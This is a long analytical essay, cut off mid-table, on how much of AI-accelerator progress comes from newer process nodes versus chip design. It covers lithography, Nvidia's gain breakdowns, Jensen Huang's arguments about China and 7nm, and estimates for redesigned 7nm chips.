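# Can older process nodes and better chip design replace cutting-edge manufacturing in AI accelerators?

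## What a process node is, and what it would mean to replace one

An AI accelerator is a chip for the arithmetic of neural networks, which is mostly multiplying large tables of numbers. Companies such as Nvidia, Google and Huawei design accelerators, and data centres link thousands of them to train and run AI models. The chips have improved because factories have made smaller transistors and because engineers have found better ways to arrange the transistors, the memory and the connections between chips. A new product usually combines both kinds of improvement, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

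Whether progress in AI accelerators comes mostly from smaller transistors or from better design has become a political question. Only a few companies can manufacture at the smallest scale, and export controls keep the most advanced chipmaking machines out of China. A country without those machines will fall further behind with every generation if progress depends mostly on smaller transistors, but it might be able to build first-rate computing hardware in its existing factories if design matters more.

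### From transistor to chip

A transistor is an electrical switch. Current flows through a silicon channel from one electrode, the source, to another, the drain, and a third, the gate, turns the current on and off. Smaller transistors generally use less energy per switch, and more of them fit in the same area. Manufacturers build transistors by the billion on a wafer, a silicon disc typically 300 mm across, and then cut the wafer into rectangles called dies. Defects ruin some dies, and the share that work is called the yield.

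Customers buy a package, which joins one or more dies to their memory and is what most people mean by a chip. Each package of Nvidia's Rubin GPU (graphics processing unit, Nvidia's term for its accelerators) holds two very large dies and 288 GB of memory, according to HotHardware's *Here's NVIDIA’s Vera Rubin AI Superchip*. Nvidia at first counted the dies separately and called a rack of 72 packages the NVL144. It now lists the Vera Rubin rack as the NVL72, so a count of "chips" can halve or double with no change to the hardware.

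A process node is one generation of chip manufacturing, with a name such as 7nm, 5nm or 3nm. In practice it is a recipe that specifies a long sequence of machines and the temperature, pressure and chemistry for each. The Taiwanese company TSMC is the largest foundry, meaning a manufacturer that makes chips to other firms' designs. Jon Y, who makes the Asianometry videos about the chip industry, told the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel that every recipe at TSMC is the result of years of secret research. TSMC's engineers tune each recipe for yield, speed and power at the same time.

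### Why node names stopped measuring anything

Process node names used to be measurements. In *The Node Is Nonsense*, the journalist Samuel Moore traces them to two dimensions that were roughly equal for decades: the length of a transistor's gate and half the distance from one metal wire to the next. Each generation shrank both by about 30 percent, which roughly halved a transistor's area (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49) and doubled the number that fit on a die.

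The two dimensions stopped matching in the mid-1990s, when chipmakers began shortening gates faster than they shrank anything else. The 130nm node had 70 nm gates. Later, gates became longer than the node name implied. Intel's 22nm transistors of 2011 had 26 nm gates, and half the wire spacing was 40 nm. Paolo Gargini, an Intel veteran who works on replacement metrics, told Moore that the number had by then "absolutely no meaning". *TSMC N2 + Next-Gen SoIC, Intel EMIB-T, Meta 3D Stacked Memory* (Koch and Patel, 2025) puts gate lengths in leading-edge devices at 10 to 20 nm, although foundries sell them under names like 3nm. Linley Gwennap complained in *Nanometer Nonsense* that both leading foundries had let customers advertise 5nm technology as 4nm.

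Engineers therefore compare nodes by physical measurements, but any single measurement can mislead. Pitch, for example, is the distance from the start of one feature to the start of the next. In *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, Ahmad and Wagner (2026), who work with SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data and teardowns to the chip industry, cut open a Huawei phone processor made by SMIC, China's leading foundry. The finest wires on SMIC's newest 7nm-class process, N+3, had a pitch of 32.5 nm, tighter than the 36 nm in the processors Intel was shipping on its much newer 18A node. Judged by pitch alone, SMIC would be ahead, but N+3 had only 113.4 million transistors per square millimetre, slightly more than TSMC's N6 (an improved 7nm process) and 38 percent less than the densest version of 18A.

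Density does not settle the matter either. In the same teardown, Apple's low-power processor core ran integer calculations 20 percent faster than Huawei's best core while drawing 1 watt against 4.5. Ahmad and Wagner blamed both SMIC's older node and Huawei's less advanced core designs. Any comparison of finished chips has this problem, because it mixes two kinds of improvement:

- **Node gain** is what better transistors and wires contribute when the design stays the same.
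- **Design gain** is what number formats, instructions, layout, packaging, networking or software contribute when the node stays the same.

Foundries publish their own estimates of how much each new node improves on the last. For the step from 7nm to 5nm, WikiChip's *TSMC Details 5 nm* reports TSMC's figures as 1.84 times the density and either 15 percent more speed at the same power or 30 percent less power at the same speed. A designer cannot get both the speed and power gains in full. A whole chip also shrinks less than its logic does. A density gain of 1.84 times would cut the area by 46 percent, but TSMC projected a cut of 35 to 40 percent for a typical phone chip, which also contains memory cells and analog circuits.

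### Printing with EUV and DUV light

The main obstacle to making newer nodes in China is lithography, the step that prints the circuit. A machine shines light through a mask that carries the pattern and focuses it on a small rectangle of the wafer, then moves to the next rectangle. Shorter wavelengths print finer features. ASML, the Dutch company that dominates the lithography market, reports that deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which use 193 nm light, print features down to 38 nm. ASML is also the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which use 13.5 nm light, and it reports a resolution of 13 nm for the standard models. Factories with EUV use it only for the most intricate layers of a chip and print the rest with DUV.

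A factory without EUV can still make features finer than 38 nm through multi-patterning. A single DUV exposure can print lines about 38 nm wide with equal gaps, but not much finer. These lines repeat every 76 nm, a distance called the pitch. To go finer, the factory prints temporary guide lines, coats their sides with a thin film, and etches the guides away. This leaves two thin walls for each guide, doubling the number of lines and halving their pitch. Repeating the process with those walls as guides doubles the number again. Ahmad and Wagner inferred that SMIC prints a pattern with a 128 nm pitch and quarters it this way to give its transistor fins a pitch of 32 nm.

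Multi-patterning takes longer and requires more precision because it adds masks and processing steps, and each added layer has to line up with those beneath it to within a few nanometres. TSMC advertises fewer masking layers and better control of variation as the benefits of EUV. According to TechInsights' *China's SMIC Plays 7 nm Card*, TSMC and Intel both made 7nm products without EUV, with longer production times and "probably lower" yields, and SMIC could use multi-patterning to reach 5nm and potentially 3nm, with further yield losses and higher costs.

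The reticle limit, the largest area a lithography machine can expose at once, restricts the size of a single die. It is 26 by 33 mm, or 858 square millimetres, on both ASML's *TWINSCAN NXE:3600D*, an EUV model, and ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:2050i*, a DUV model. TechSpot notes that many large AI processors are already close to this limit, so a designer on an older node cannot make up for bigger transistors with a bigger die. A full-size die could hold at most about 97 billion transistors at the density of SMIC's N+3, and nearly 160 billion at the density of Intel's 18A in its tightest form. Real designs hold fewer, but the ratio gives a sense of the density disadvantage. A chip that needs more silicon than one die allows has to combine several dies in a package.

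### Memory, number formats and speed

An accelerator also needs data, and it sits idle when the data arrives late. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) reduces this delay by placing stacks of memory dies right beside the processor. HBM4, the generation in Rubin, has 2,048 connections per stack, each carrying 8 gigabits a second, for a total of about 2 terabytes a second (James, 2025). One stack can hold up to 64 GB. Bandwidth often limits a model's speed more than arithmetic does, because a chip producing text must repeatedly read the model's stored values from memory.

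A number format fixes how many bits represent each of those values: 32 in FP32, 16 in FP16, 8 in FP8 and 4 in FP4. Using fewer bits allows smaller circuits and reduces the data to be moved, but loses some precision. It also raises a chip's advertised speed. NVIDIA rates a data centre of 40,000 Rubin GPUs at 160 exaFLOP/s in 16-bit formats, 700 in 8-bit training formats and 2,000 when running models in its 4-bit format. (FLOP/s means arithmetic operations per second, and an exaFLOP/s is a billion billion of them.) The same chips are thus rated 12.5 times faster in the 4-bit format than in 16-bit formats. Comparing an old chip's 16-bit figure with a new chip's 4-bit figure therefore attributes to manufacturing a gain that came from the number format.

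All of these are peak figures, the speed a chip would reach if every circuit were busy all the time. The speed delivered on a real workload can be very different. Dylan Patel, founder of SemiAnalysis, gave Dwarkesh Patel an example in *Dylan Patel*. Hopper and Blackwell are successive generations of Nvidia accelerator on essentially the same node, and their peak speeds differ by a factor of two or three. When they run large Chinese models such as DeepSeek at 100 tokens (word fragments) a second, he said, the difference is on the order of 20. That is a rough figure from a conversation and covers one kind of job at one speed, so it should not be taken as the overall difference between the two generations.

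He attributed the divergence largely to communication. Large models do not fit on one chip, and data slows down each time it leaves one. Designers therefore build scale-up domains, which are groups of chips with links so fast that the group works almost as a single processor. The 72 GPUs in an NVL72 rack form one such domain. Dylan Patel estimates that data moves between chips inside a rack roughly ten times as fast as between racks.

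### Three meanings of "substitute"

Replacing newer nodes with older ones can mean any of three things. *Chip substitution* means one older-node chip matches one newer chip. *System substitution* means a group of older-node chips matches a system of newer ones, but uses more electricity and costs more money. *National substitution* means a country's entire older-node output matches a rival's entire output.

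These can differ widely. Suppose a new chip delivers 8 units of work a second and draws 1 kilowatt, while an older-node chip delivers 2 units a second and draws half a kilowatt. Chip substitution fails because the older chip does only a quarter of the work.

A system of 100 new chips would deliver 800 units on 100 kilowatts. If no speed were lost, 400 old chips would match it. But if the larger system loses a fifth of its speed because more data has to travel between chips, the builder needs 500 old chips (500 × 2 × 0.8 = 800), which draw 250 kilowatts. With cheap electricity, the builder may be able to afford this, in which case system substitution succeeds.

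Finally, suppose the country with new factories makes a million chips a year and the country with old factories makes 500,000. The second country can build a thousand of those matching systems, but its total is still only 800,000 units against its rival's 8 million, so national substitution fails badly. If it made six million old chips a year instead, its total would exceed its rival's, even though each chip would be just as inferior as before.

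The relevant comparison depends on how the compute is used. A laboratory trains a model on one large system, so system substitution may be enough to produce a single very capable model. Serving that model to millions of people, or running thousands of research experiments alongside it, draws on the national total of compute. Frontier compute includes both kinds of use, since it is the computing needed to train the most capable current models and to run them at scale.

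### The argument for older nodes

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, makes the clearest case that older nodes can substitute for newer ones. In *Jensen Huang*, an April 2026 interview, Dwarkesh Patel asked him whether American companies should sell AI chips to China. Patel, who said he was unsure and would play devil's advocate, cited estimates that China, confined to 7nm, can produce about a tenth as much computing power as the United States. Huang answered that AI is a parallel computing problem and that China has so much electricity that it could "gang up more chips, even if they're 7nm". Nvidia has a commercial stake in this view, since looser rules would let it compete again in China, where Huang says it once held a large share of the market and no longer does.

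Huang did not set out his case in steps. Reconstructed from his answers, it has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Most of each generation's gain comes from design.
2. Engineers can achieve those design gains on older nodes.
3. More chips and more power close the gap that remains.
4. A country limited to older nodes can make enough such chips.

Therefore, controls on chips and chipmaking tools do little to limit frontier compute.

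Huang argued that design matters a great deal, and attributed only a small part of the improvement from Hopper to Blackwell to transistors. When discussing design on older nodes, he said that 5nm is nowhere near ten times better than 7nm, and stressed architecture and networking. Asked whether Nvidia would ever return to 7nm, he said the engineering cost ruled it out, but that he would do it "in a heartbeat" if the world could never get more capacity. He also said that 7nm chips are "essentially Hopper". That overrates them, because Nvidia's own 7nm accelerator was the A100, which came a generation before Hopper.

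He based his case for sheer numbers on electricity, arguing that a country with power to spare has little reason to care how much work it gets from each watt. He cited a record year at Huawei and said China has plenty of logic chips and HBM2, an older generation of high-bandwidth memory. When pressed on how many chips Huawei had shipped, he said only "millions."

Huang also pointed to better algorithms and the number of Chinese researchers who devise them. The four premises omit this part of the argument because published algorithms are equally available to owners of newer chips.

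Dwarkesh Patel and Huang applied different tests at several points. When Patel said that Huawei's 910C accelerator offers a half to a third of what Nvidia's H200 does, Huang replied that the Chinese "use twice as many". His reply is about systems built from many chips, while the estimate of one tenth is about national output, so both could be true.

They also disagreed about how much computing is enough. Huang did not predict parity. He said that the United States should always have more, and that China had already passed the threshold at which its critics' fears would apply. Dwarkesh Patel rejected the idea of a threshold because any additional computing trains a better model or runs more copies of it, and a million automated hackers are more dangerous than a thousand. The conclusion requires only system substitution and a moderate supply of chips if Huang is right about this, but something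 close to national substitution, which is far harder, if Patel is.

The premises depend on one another numerically as well as logically. In the invented example, a redesign that doubled the old chip's output from 2 units to 4 at the same power would cut the matching system from 500 chips to 250, its electricity from 250 kilowatts to 125, and the number of wafers the factory needs by half. If design contributes less than Huang believes, or if some design improvements work only on newer nodes, the country will need more chips to close the gap, more factory capacity to make them, and more electricity to run them.

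## How much of each generation's gain comes from the node

Huang's first premise is that most of the improvement in AI chips comes from design. The main evidence comes from his own company, Nvidia. Its chief scientist, Bill Dally, has twice split the gains of its chips into factors, and both times he attributed a small part to the manufacturing process. Nvidia designs chips and pays other firms to make them, so it has some interest in crediting design. But Dally explains how he reached his figures, and they can be checked against other data.

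### Dally's two breakdowns

In *Hardware for Deep Learning*, a talk at the Hot Chips engineering conference, Dally (2023) compared Nvidia's chips from the K20X of 2012 to the H100. Peak speed per chip rose 1,000 times in roughly ten years, from about 4 trillion operations a second to 4,000 trillion. Dally (2026) extended the comparison to Blackwell in *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series*, a talk in Singapore posted in June 2026, and reported a gain of 5,000 times in twelve years.

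| Source of gain | 2023 breakdown | Share | 2026 breakdown | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number formats | 16× | 40% | 32× | 41% |
| Complex instructions | 12.5× | 37% | about 13× | 30% |
| Process node | 2.5× | 13% | 3× | 13% |
| Sparsity | 2× | 10% | 2× | 8% |
| Two dies in a package | – | – | 2× | 8% |
| Total | 1,000× | 100% | 5,000× | 100% |

The 2026 figure for instructions is what remains after dividing 5,000 by the other four factors.

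Because the factors multiply, the table calculates each factor's share of the gain in doublings. A 1,000-fold gain is about ten doublings, and the process factor of 2.5 accounts for 1.3 of them, or 13 percent. A 5,000-fold gain is 12.3 doublings, and a process factor of 3 accounts for 1.6 of them, also 13 percent.

Huang's numbers give a similar share. He told Dwarkesh Patel that Blackwell was 50 times Hopper, and that the transistors had improved by "call it 75%". On a log scale, a factor of 1.75 is 14 percent of a factor of 50. The three similar results all come from Nvidia, so they aren't independent confirmation, and Huang's has a much looser basis than Dally's.

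### Why each factor saves energy

A chip can only draw so much power before it overheats, so a design that uses less energy per operation can do more operations per second. Dally explains most of his factors in terms of energy per operation.

Smaller number formats save energy mainly in multiplication. A circuit multiplies much as a person does on paper, combining every digit of one number with every digit of the other, so the work grows with the square of the number of bits. Dally said that each halving of the bits therefore saves a factor of about four. Three halvings, from 32 bits to 4, would then save a factor of 64, but he credited formats with only 32. The reason may be that addition saves less. His earlier slides list 3.7 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) for a 32-bit multiplication and 1.1 for a 16-bit one, but 0.9 and 0.4 for addition. The total for one multiplication and one addition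 therefore falls from 4.6 picojoules to 1.5, a factor of about 3.07, and three such reductions multiply to about 29. By the same reasoning, the factor of 16 in the 2023 breakdown looks high, since it covers only two halvings.

A chip uses energy to fetch and decode each instruction and collect the numbers it applies to, so complex instructions save energy by spreading this overhead over more operations. Dally put the overhead at 30 picojoules per instruction, whatever the instruction does. He gave all these energies for an old 45nm process, so that only the design differs. A simple instruction that performs two operations, a 16-bit multiplication and an addition, uses 1.5 picojoules for the arithmetic, so about 95 percent of its energy is overhead. The matrix instruction that Nvidia introduced in 2017, which runs on circuits called tensor cores, performs 128 operations at once, using 110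 picojoules for the arithmetic and the same 30 for overhead. The energy per operation falls from 15.75 picojoules to 1.1, a factor of 14, which is close to the 12.5 and 13 in the table.

Sparsity means skipping multiplications by zero. Since the A100 of 2020, Nvidia's chips have been able to do this when at least two of every four neighbouring values in a model are zero. Developers have to create that pattern by setting the model's smallest values to zero and retraining the rest. Only models prepared this way get the factor of two.

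A Blackwell package doubles output by using two dies instead of one, which saves no energy. Dally admitted that "we kind of cheated a little bit" in counting them as one GPU. Packaging counts as a design gain here, but this gain uses twice as much of the factory's silicon.

A newer node saves energy through shorter wires as well as smaller transistors. To isolate the node's effect, Dally used performance per watt. He found a threefold improvement from 28nm to 4nm, compared with the factor of about seven that the node names suggest. He noted that the spacing of the metal wires, which he considers the measurement that matters, had also shrunk by a factor of slightly less than three. Merritt's *Heeding Huang's Law*, Nvidia's account of the 2023 talk, gives a factor of 2.5 for the shorter move from 28nm to 5nm.

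### What the breakdowns leave out

Starting the comparison at the K20X makes design look better than starting at a later chip would. The K20X's generation, Kepler, was built for graphics and scientific computing, which need 32-bit and 64-bit numbers. Adapting the chips to neural networks brought very large gains, but a company can make that change only once. By 2017, the V100 already had 16-bit arithmetic and matrix instructions. Dally's chart shows a further 32-fold rise from the V100 to the H100, but it switches from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic and starts to count the gain from skipping zeros (sparsity). In 16-bit arithmetic without sparsity, the rise was only about eightfold.

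*Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023), by the research organisation Epoch AI, provides another way to divide up the 1,000. It reports that the H100 is about 30 times as fast in 8-bit matrix arithmetic as in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. That puts its ordinary 32-bit speed at roughly 66 trillion operations a second, 17 times that of the K20X. Multiplying 17 by 30, and by 2 for sparsity, gives 1,020.

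This part of the comparison uses neither smaller formats nor matrix instructions, so they cannot explain the 17-fold gain. Some of that gain comes from using more power. Nvidia rated the K20X at 235 watts and the H100 at 700, which leaves a gain of about 5.6 per watt. On Dally's own measure, then, the process can hardly have contributed more than a factor of 5.6, or a quarter of the whole gain. His estimate of 2.5 is well within that limit, and better circuits and layout could account for the difference. But his list omits the extra power. If all his factors are energy savings, they should multiply to about 340 instead of 1,000, so at least one of them must be too high.

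Performance per watt also doesn't account for transistor density. The K20X had 7.1 billion transistors, and the H100 has 80 billion. At the K20X's density, even a die at the reticle limit would hold only about 11 billion. A single die in 2012 could therefore have held about a seventh of the H100's design, without many of its matrix units. Measured by output per die, the newer node was worth at least a factor of seven, or 29 percent of the thousandfold gain on a log scale, even before counting faster switching. Part of the gain Dally lists under instructions needed the extra transistors.

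The right measure depends on what is in short supply. An American company that cannot get enough electricity should care most about performance per watt, to which the node contributes little. If Huang is right that China has power to spare, output per die is the better measure there, and the node contributes more to it. The low process factor therefore supports his first premise only when gains are measured by performance per watt, which China should ignore if his third premise is correct.

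### Three chips in the same number format

Comparing chips in a single number format avoids several of these problems. The table below compares Nvidia's main accelerators of 2020, 2022 and 2024 on dense 16-bit arithmetic. One TFLOP/s is a trillion operations a second.

| | A100 | H100 | B200 | Change, A100 to B200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Node | 7nm | 4nm-class | 4nm-class | |
| TFLOP/s per package | 312 | 990 | 2,250 | 7.2× |
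| Dies per package | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2× |
| TFLOP/s per die | 312 | 990 | 1,125 | 3.6× |
| Rated power (watts) | 400 | 700 | 1,000 | 2.5× |
| TFLOP/s per watt | 0.78 | 1.41 | 2.25 | 2.9× |
| Transistors per die (billions) | 54 | 80 | 104 | 1.9× |

The A100's speed is Dally's figure of 1,248 for sparse 8-bit arithmetic, halved once for sparsity and once for the format. The H100's speed comes from Epoch AI. The B200's speed and efficiency match the highest values for the top-performing chips of each year in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026), a study of 102 chips by MIT researchers. Nvidia published the A100's power and the transistor counts.

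The table makes Huang's 75 percent hard to interpret. Hopper (the H100) and Blackwell (the B200) both use 4nm-class versions of TSMC's 5nm technology, so the node barely changed between them. Transistor counts rose by 30 percent per die and 160 percent per package, neither of which is close to 75 percent. Huang probably used a rule of thumb. Elsewhere in the interview he put Moore's law, the historical trend towards more transistors per chip, at about 25 percent a year, and he said the two generations were three years apart. Three times 25 is 75, although compound growth would give 95.

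His figure of 50 has a different basis again. He described it as a gain in energy efficiency and credited it to changes across the whole system, including the processors, the network, the software and how models are spread over many chips. It is therefore the gain delivered when serving models under favourable conditions. Dylan Patel's rough estimate for one such job, in the earlier interview, was nearer 20. Software accounts for part of such gains. Dally said six months of tuning, with no change to the hardware, made the H100 two and a half to three times as fast on a standard set of tests.

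The 14 percent derived from Huang's remarks thus comes from comparing a rule of thumb with a favourable result for a whole system. The transistors' share depends heavily on which total gain is used. In dense 16-bit arithmetic, a B200 package is only 2.3 times as fast as an H100, and if transistors had contributed a 75 percent improvement, they would account for about two thirds of that gain.

The node hardly changed between Hopper and Blackwell, so that step is a more useful test of what design can do alone. It supports Huang in one respect, because serving models improved greatly with almost no help from smaller transistors. But each die's speed in dense 16-bit arithmetic rose by only 14 percent, whereas it more than tripled in the previous step, when Nvidia moved from 7nm to a 4nm-class node. The node accounts for only part of that earlier increase, because Hopper also had redesigned matrix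 units and drew 75 percent more power. Two steps are too few to establish a pattern, but they suggest that when Nvidia had to stay on much the same node, its gains came from smaller number formats, more silicon per package and better connections, and much less from the basic arithmetic of each die.

The 7.2-fold gain per package from the A100 to the B200 is roughly the product of a factor of 2 from the second die, 1.9 from more transistors on each die, and 1.9 from more work per transistor. Measured in doublings, each accounts for about a third of the gain. The increase in transistors per die comes largely from the node, since Nvidia's dies were already close to the size limit, although tighter layout also helped. The increase in work per transistor comes from both design and higher clock speeds, which better transistors make easier to reach.

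Efficiency rose by a factor of 2.9. TSMC claims that moving from 7nm to 5nm cuts power by 30 percent at the same speed, which improves efficiency by a factor of 1.43, or about a third of the total gain counted in doublings. TSMC also advertises 22 percent better power efficiency for N4P, an improved member of the 5nm family, than for the original 5nm process. If Nvidia's custom version matches N4P, the node's share rises to about half. The node therefore seems to supply between a third and a half of the gain when the number format is fixed, compared with an eighth in Dally's breakdowns.

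### What the foundry promises from 7nm to 2nm

TSMC's claims for later nodes show how much more a company loses by staying at 7nm. All the figures are TSMC's own, and Koch and Patel report the ones for 2nm.

| Step | Density | Speed at the same power | Or: power at the same speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7nm to 5nm | 1.84× | +15% | −30% |
| 5nm to 3nm | up to 1.7× | up to +15% | up to −30% |
| 3nm to 2nm | more than 1.15× | +15% | −30% |
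| All three | about 3.6× | about +52% | about −66% |

The promised gains in speed and power are almost the same at every step, while the gain in density has shrunk sharply. The density figures do not all describe the same mix of circuits, however. Over all three steps, a chip could do the same work on about a third of the power, making it 2.9 times as efficient. That total is closer to an upper limit than to a forecast, because the figures come from the seller and describe favourable circuits.

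On-chip memory lowers the benefit further. Accelerators keep the data they are working on in small, fast memory cells called SRAM, which take up a large part of the die. TSMC's standard SRAM cell shrank from 0.027 square micrometres at 7nm to 0.021 at 5nm, but did not shrink further in N3E, its main 3nm process. A designer who moves from 5nm to N3E can fit much more logic into the same area, but hardly any more memory.

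A newer node also does little for a chip that spends its time waiting for data from outside the chip. Davies and Sankaralingam (2025) modeled this effect in *Defying Moore* and estimate that moving a chip from 12nm to 3nm speeds up large language models by at most 2.9 times, and moving from 7nm to 3nm by at most 1.45 times.

Their model divides a program's running time into three parts. One part is limited by arithmetic, one by the speed of external memory, and one by delays that neither would cure. If these parts take up the fractions *c*, *m* and *d* of the original time, and a new node speeds them up by *S*c, *S*m and *S*d, then

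speedup = 1 / (*c*/*S*c + *m*/*S*m + *d*/*S*d).

For language models they set *c* at 0.64, *m* at 0.26 and *d* at 0.10. Going from 12nm to 3nm, they assume 6.7 times as much arithmetic circuitry and a clock 2.165 times as fast, so arithmetic runs 14.5 times as fast. This is a generous estimate of the node's effect, because for the step from 7nm to 5nm alone, their table combines 30 percent less power with 45 percent more speed, whereas TSMC offers 30 percent less power or 15 percent more speed. A typical setting of the model shortens the delays by a factor of 2.6. They hold memory speed fixed, on the grounds that a chip on an old node can connect to fast memory too. The new running time is then 0.044 + 0.26 + 0.039 = 0.343 of the original, a speedup of 2.9.

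Three quarters of the remaining time is spent waiting for memory, so the result depends largely on the assumption that memory stays the same. Davies and Sankaralingam tested the equation by predicting how much faster the A100 would run six standard programs than the V100, this time including the A100's faster memory. The predicted speedup for the language model BERT was 2.3 times, and the measured speedup was 2.1. For a recommendation system, the prediction was 1.8 times and the measurement 1.2. The equation therefore works reasonably well for language models. The assumption of fixed memory is more questionable, since Nvidia usually improves both memory and node over a few generations.

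In the same equation, doubling memory speed on the 12nm chip makes the program only 1.15 times as fast, because arithmetic still takes up most of the time. Moving to 3nm with the old memory makes it 2.9 times as fast. Doing both makes it 4.7 times as fast, compared with roughly 3.4 if the two gains were independent, because each change helps more when the other is also made. The extra gain comes from the combination, so any division into node gain and design gain has to assign it somewhat arbitrarily. *Computer Architecture's AlphaZero Moment* (2026) cites the 2.9 figure under the heading "Architecture now dominates process", but a model with fixed memory can't support a conclusion that strong.

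### Longer trends

Statistics on many chips avoid the problem of picking a convenient starting point, but they separate causes less cleanly. In *Summarizing CPU and GPU Design Trends with Product Data*, Sun, Bohm Agostini and colleagues (2019) examined more than 4,000 processors and concluded that smaller transistors remained critical to progress. They also found that GPUs had gained from higher clock speeds, more power and larger dies, and they expected design to matter more in future.

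Epoch AI's 2023 study covered 47 accelerators used in machine learning, along with 1,948 other GPUs. Speed in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic doubled every 2.3 years, close to the pace of Moore's law. Energy efficiency doubled only every three years, and memory bandwidth about every four. New number formats and matrix units added gains beyond this trend. On the same chip, they made 16-bit arithmetic about 8 times as fast as ordinary 32-bit arithmetic on average, and 8-bit arithmetic about 13 times as fast. Epoch AI equates such gains with three to nine years of ordinary progress.

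Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the dense 16-bit speed of Nvidia's data-centre chips doubled every 1.43 years from 2007 to 2025. That is growth of 62 percent a year, compared with Epoch AI's 36 percent for the same format. Epoch AI includes many other makers' chips and treats matrix units as a separate category. Del Sozzo and colleagues use the matrix units' speed as soon as a chip has them, and the 32-bit speed for chips too old to support 16-bit arithmetic, so their trend includes the one-time gains from moving to 16 bits and adding matrix units.

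Even so, it is much slower than "Huang's law", the popular name for the rapid growth in Nvidia's peak speeds. Huang's 2024 version showed a thousandfold gain in eight years, from 19 TFLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic to 20,000 in sparse 4-bit arithmetic. The later chip reaches 2,250 TFLOP/s in dense 16-bit arithmetic, a 118-fold gain. Del Sozzo and colleagues put the growth in Huang's version at 138 percent a year and reject it as a guide to the future, because number formats cannot keep shrinking.

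They also found that the efficiency of Nvidia's best chips in 16-bit arithmetic had risen by 55 percent a year. As a rough comparison, TSMC's claims for its nodes imply a gain of about 15 percent a year between the start of volume production at 7nm in 2018 and at 2nm in late 2025. At that rate, efficiency doubles a little under a third as often as it did in Nvidia's chips. The periods do not match and TSMC's claims are optimistic, but the result is close to the lower estimate from the A100 and B200.

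By most of these estimates, design has supplied more than half of the gain in energy efficiency and advertised peak speed, so Huang's first premise holds for those two measures. It is weaker for output per die with the number format fixed, where the node's share approaches half. That measure matters most to a country with plenty of power and few advanced factories.

The balance between node and design gains could shift, because the largest source of design gains is running out. In both of Dally's breakdowns, about 40 percent of the doublings came from shrinking number formats from 32 bits to 8 and then to 4, and only two more halvings would reach a single bit. Dally expects Nvidia to go well below four bits, and he pointed out that coding methods can store a value in less than one bit on average, but he said the next step would be harder than the early ones. He also expects less from future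 nodes, so both kinds of gain may slow together.

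## Which design gains can be moved to an older node

Huang's second premise is that engineers can achieve recent design gains on older nodes. Whether they can do so on a single die depends on the gain. Some gains need no extra transistors, others use area or power that could have gone to arithmetic, and others come from fitting more circuits onto the die.

### What moves freely and what does not

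Smaller number formats, matrix instructions and sparsity should move to a 7nm chip with almost no difficulty. The A100, a 7nm chip, already had matrix instructions and could skip zeros, and it could perform 624 trillion operations a second on 8-bit integers. Smaller formats also save space, because a multiplier's area and energy use grow roughly with the square of the number of bits. Two 8-bit multipliers therefore need about half the area of one 16-bit multiplier.

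Software does not depend on the factory, although programmers have to tune it to each chip. A company that cannot build on Nvidia's software also has to write its own. In a 2026 analysis of Huawei's chips, Epoch AI judges Huawei's software far less mature than Nvidia's and expects it to get less out of the same hardware.

Other improvements are possible at 7nm but take up part of the die. *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* (Xu, 2025), a speech by one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, describes several in the Ascend 950, the company's newest accelerator. The chip has more circuitry for operations other than matrix multiplication, can fetch data from memory in smaller pieces, and has links to other chips that carry 2.5 times as much data as its predecessor's. On a denser node, the same additions would leave more of the die free for arithmetic.

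Density matters most when the goal is a large amount of computing on one die. In *Defying Moore*, Davies and Sankaralingam simulated AI chips on a 12nm node that left out GPU parts neural networks don't need, such as very large register files (on-chip stores for the numbers in use). Their alternative to the A100 had almost the same peak speed, but ran a standard set of AI programs 2.5 times as fast and trained models 2.2 times as fast, because its arithmetic units spent less time waiting.

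The H100 was harder to match. A 12nm chip with the same peak speed would have exceeded the reticle limit, so the proposed design reaches 590 TFLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, against 756 for the lower-power version of the H100. The simulated advantage fell to 1.4 times for running models and 1.1 times for training, and the H100 was faster at training the language model BERT. Nobody has built either design, and both assume a clock speed of 2.4 GHz, compared with 1.4 GHz for Nvidia's chips. Even with those favourable assumptions, the design lost most of its advantage when the rival chip was one node newer.

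### Redesigning the A100

Dwarkesh Patel asked Dylan Patel why, if the supply of EUV machines limits production, companies don't go back to making AI chips in the old 7nm factories. He said Nvidia's Blackwell was only about three times as fast as the A100 in 16-bit arithmetic, and some of that gain came from design improvements that Nvidia could repeat at 7nm.

Dylan Patel answered that the comparison was unfair. Nvidia designed the A100 around 16-bit arithmetic, Hopper around 8-bit and Rubin mainly around 4-bit, so a comparison in 16-bit arithmetic understates the newer chips' performance. A fairer test would compare them with a new 7nm chip designed for today's formats.

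Two rough estimates show how such a chip might perform. Both assume the A100's 54 billion transistors on a die close to the largest a factory can print, and count only dense arithmetic, without the gain from skipping zeros.

The conservative estimate changes only the matrix units. It assumes that the clock speed stays the same and that the rest of the chip delivers the same number of bits to those units per cycle. Halving the size of each value then doubles the number of values delivered, so the A100's 312 TFLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic becomes 624 in 8-bit and about 1,250 in 4-bit. The new multipliers fit easily and use less energy than the old ones, so the chip should stay within the A100's 400 watts.

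The optimistic estimate is for a chip that copies the design of Nvidia's B200 with the smaller number of transistors. The B200 has 208 billion transistors across its two dies, so the copy would have 26 percent as many. If speed falls in proportion, the copy would reach 584 TFLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. If speed also doubles each time the number of bits is halved, it would reach about 1,170 TFLOP/s in 8-bit and 2,340 TFLOP/s in 4-bit.

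On the B200's own node, 26 percent of its 1,000 watts would be 260 watts. The same speed would take about 370 watts without the 30 percent power saving that TSMC claims for the move from 7nm to 5nm. If Nvidia's version of the process also has the 22 percent better efficiency of N4P, the figure is closer to 450 watts.

| | Conservative redesign | Optimistic redesign | Ascend 950 | One B200 die |
|---|---|---|---|---|
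| Node | 7nm | 7nm | 7nm-class | 4nm-class |
| 8-bit TFLOP/s | 624 | 1,170 | 1,000 | 2,250 |
| 4-bit TFLOP/s | 1,250 | 2,340 | 2,000 | 4,500 |
| Power (watts) | up to 400 | 370–450 | – | 500 |

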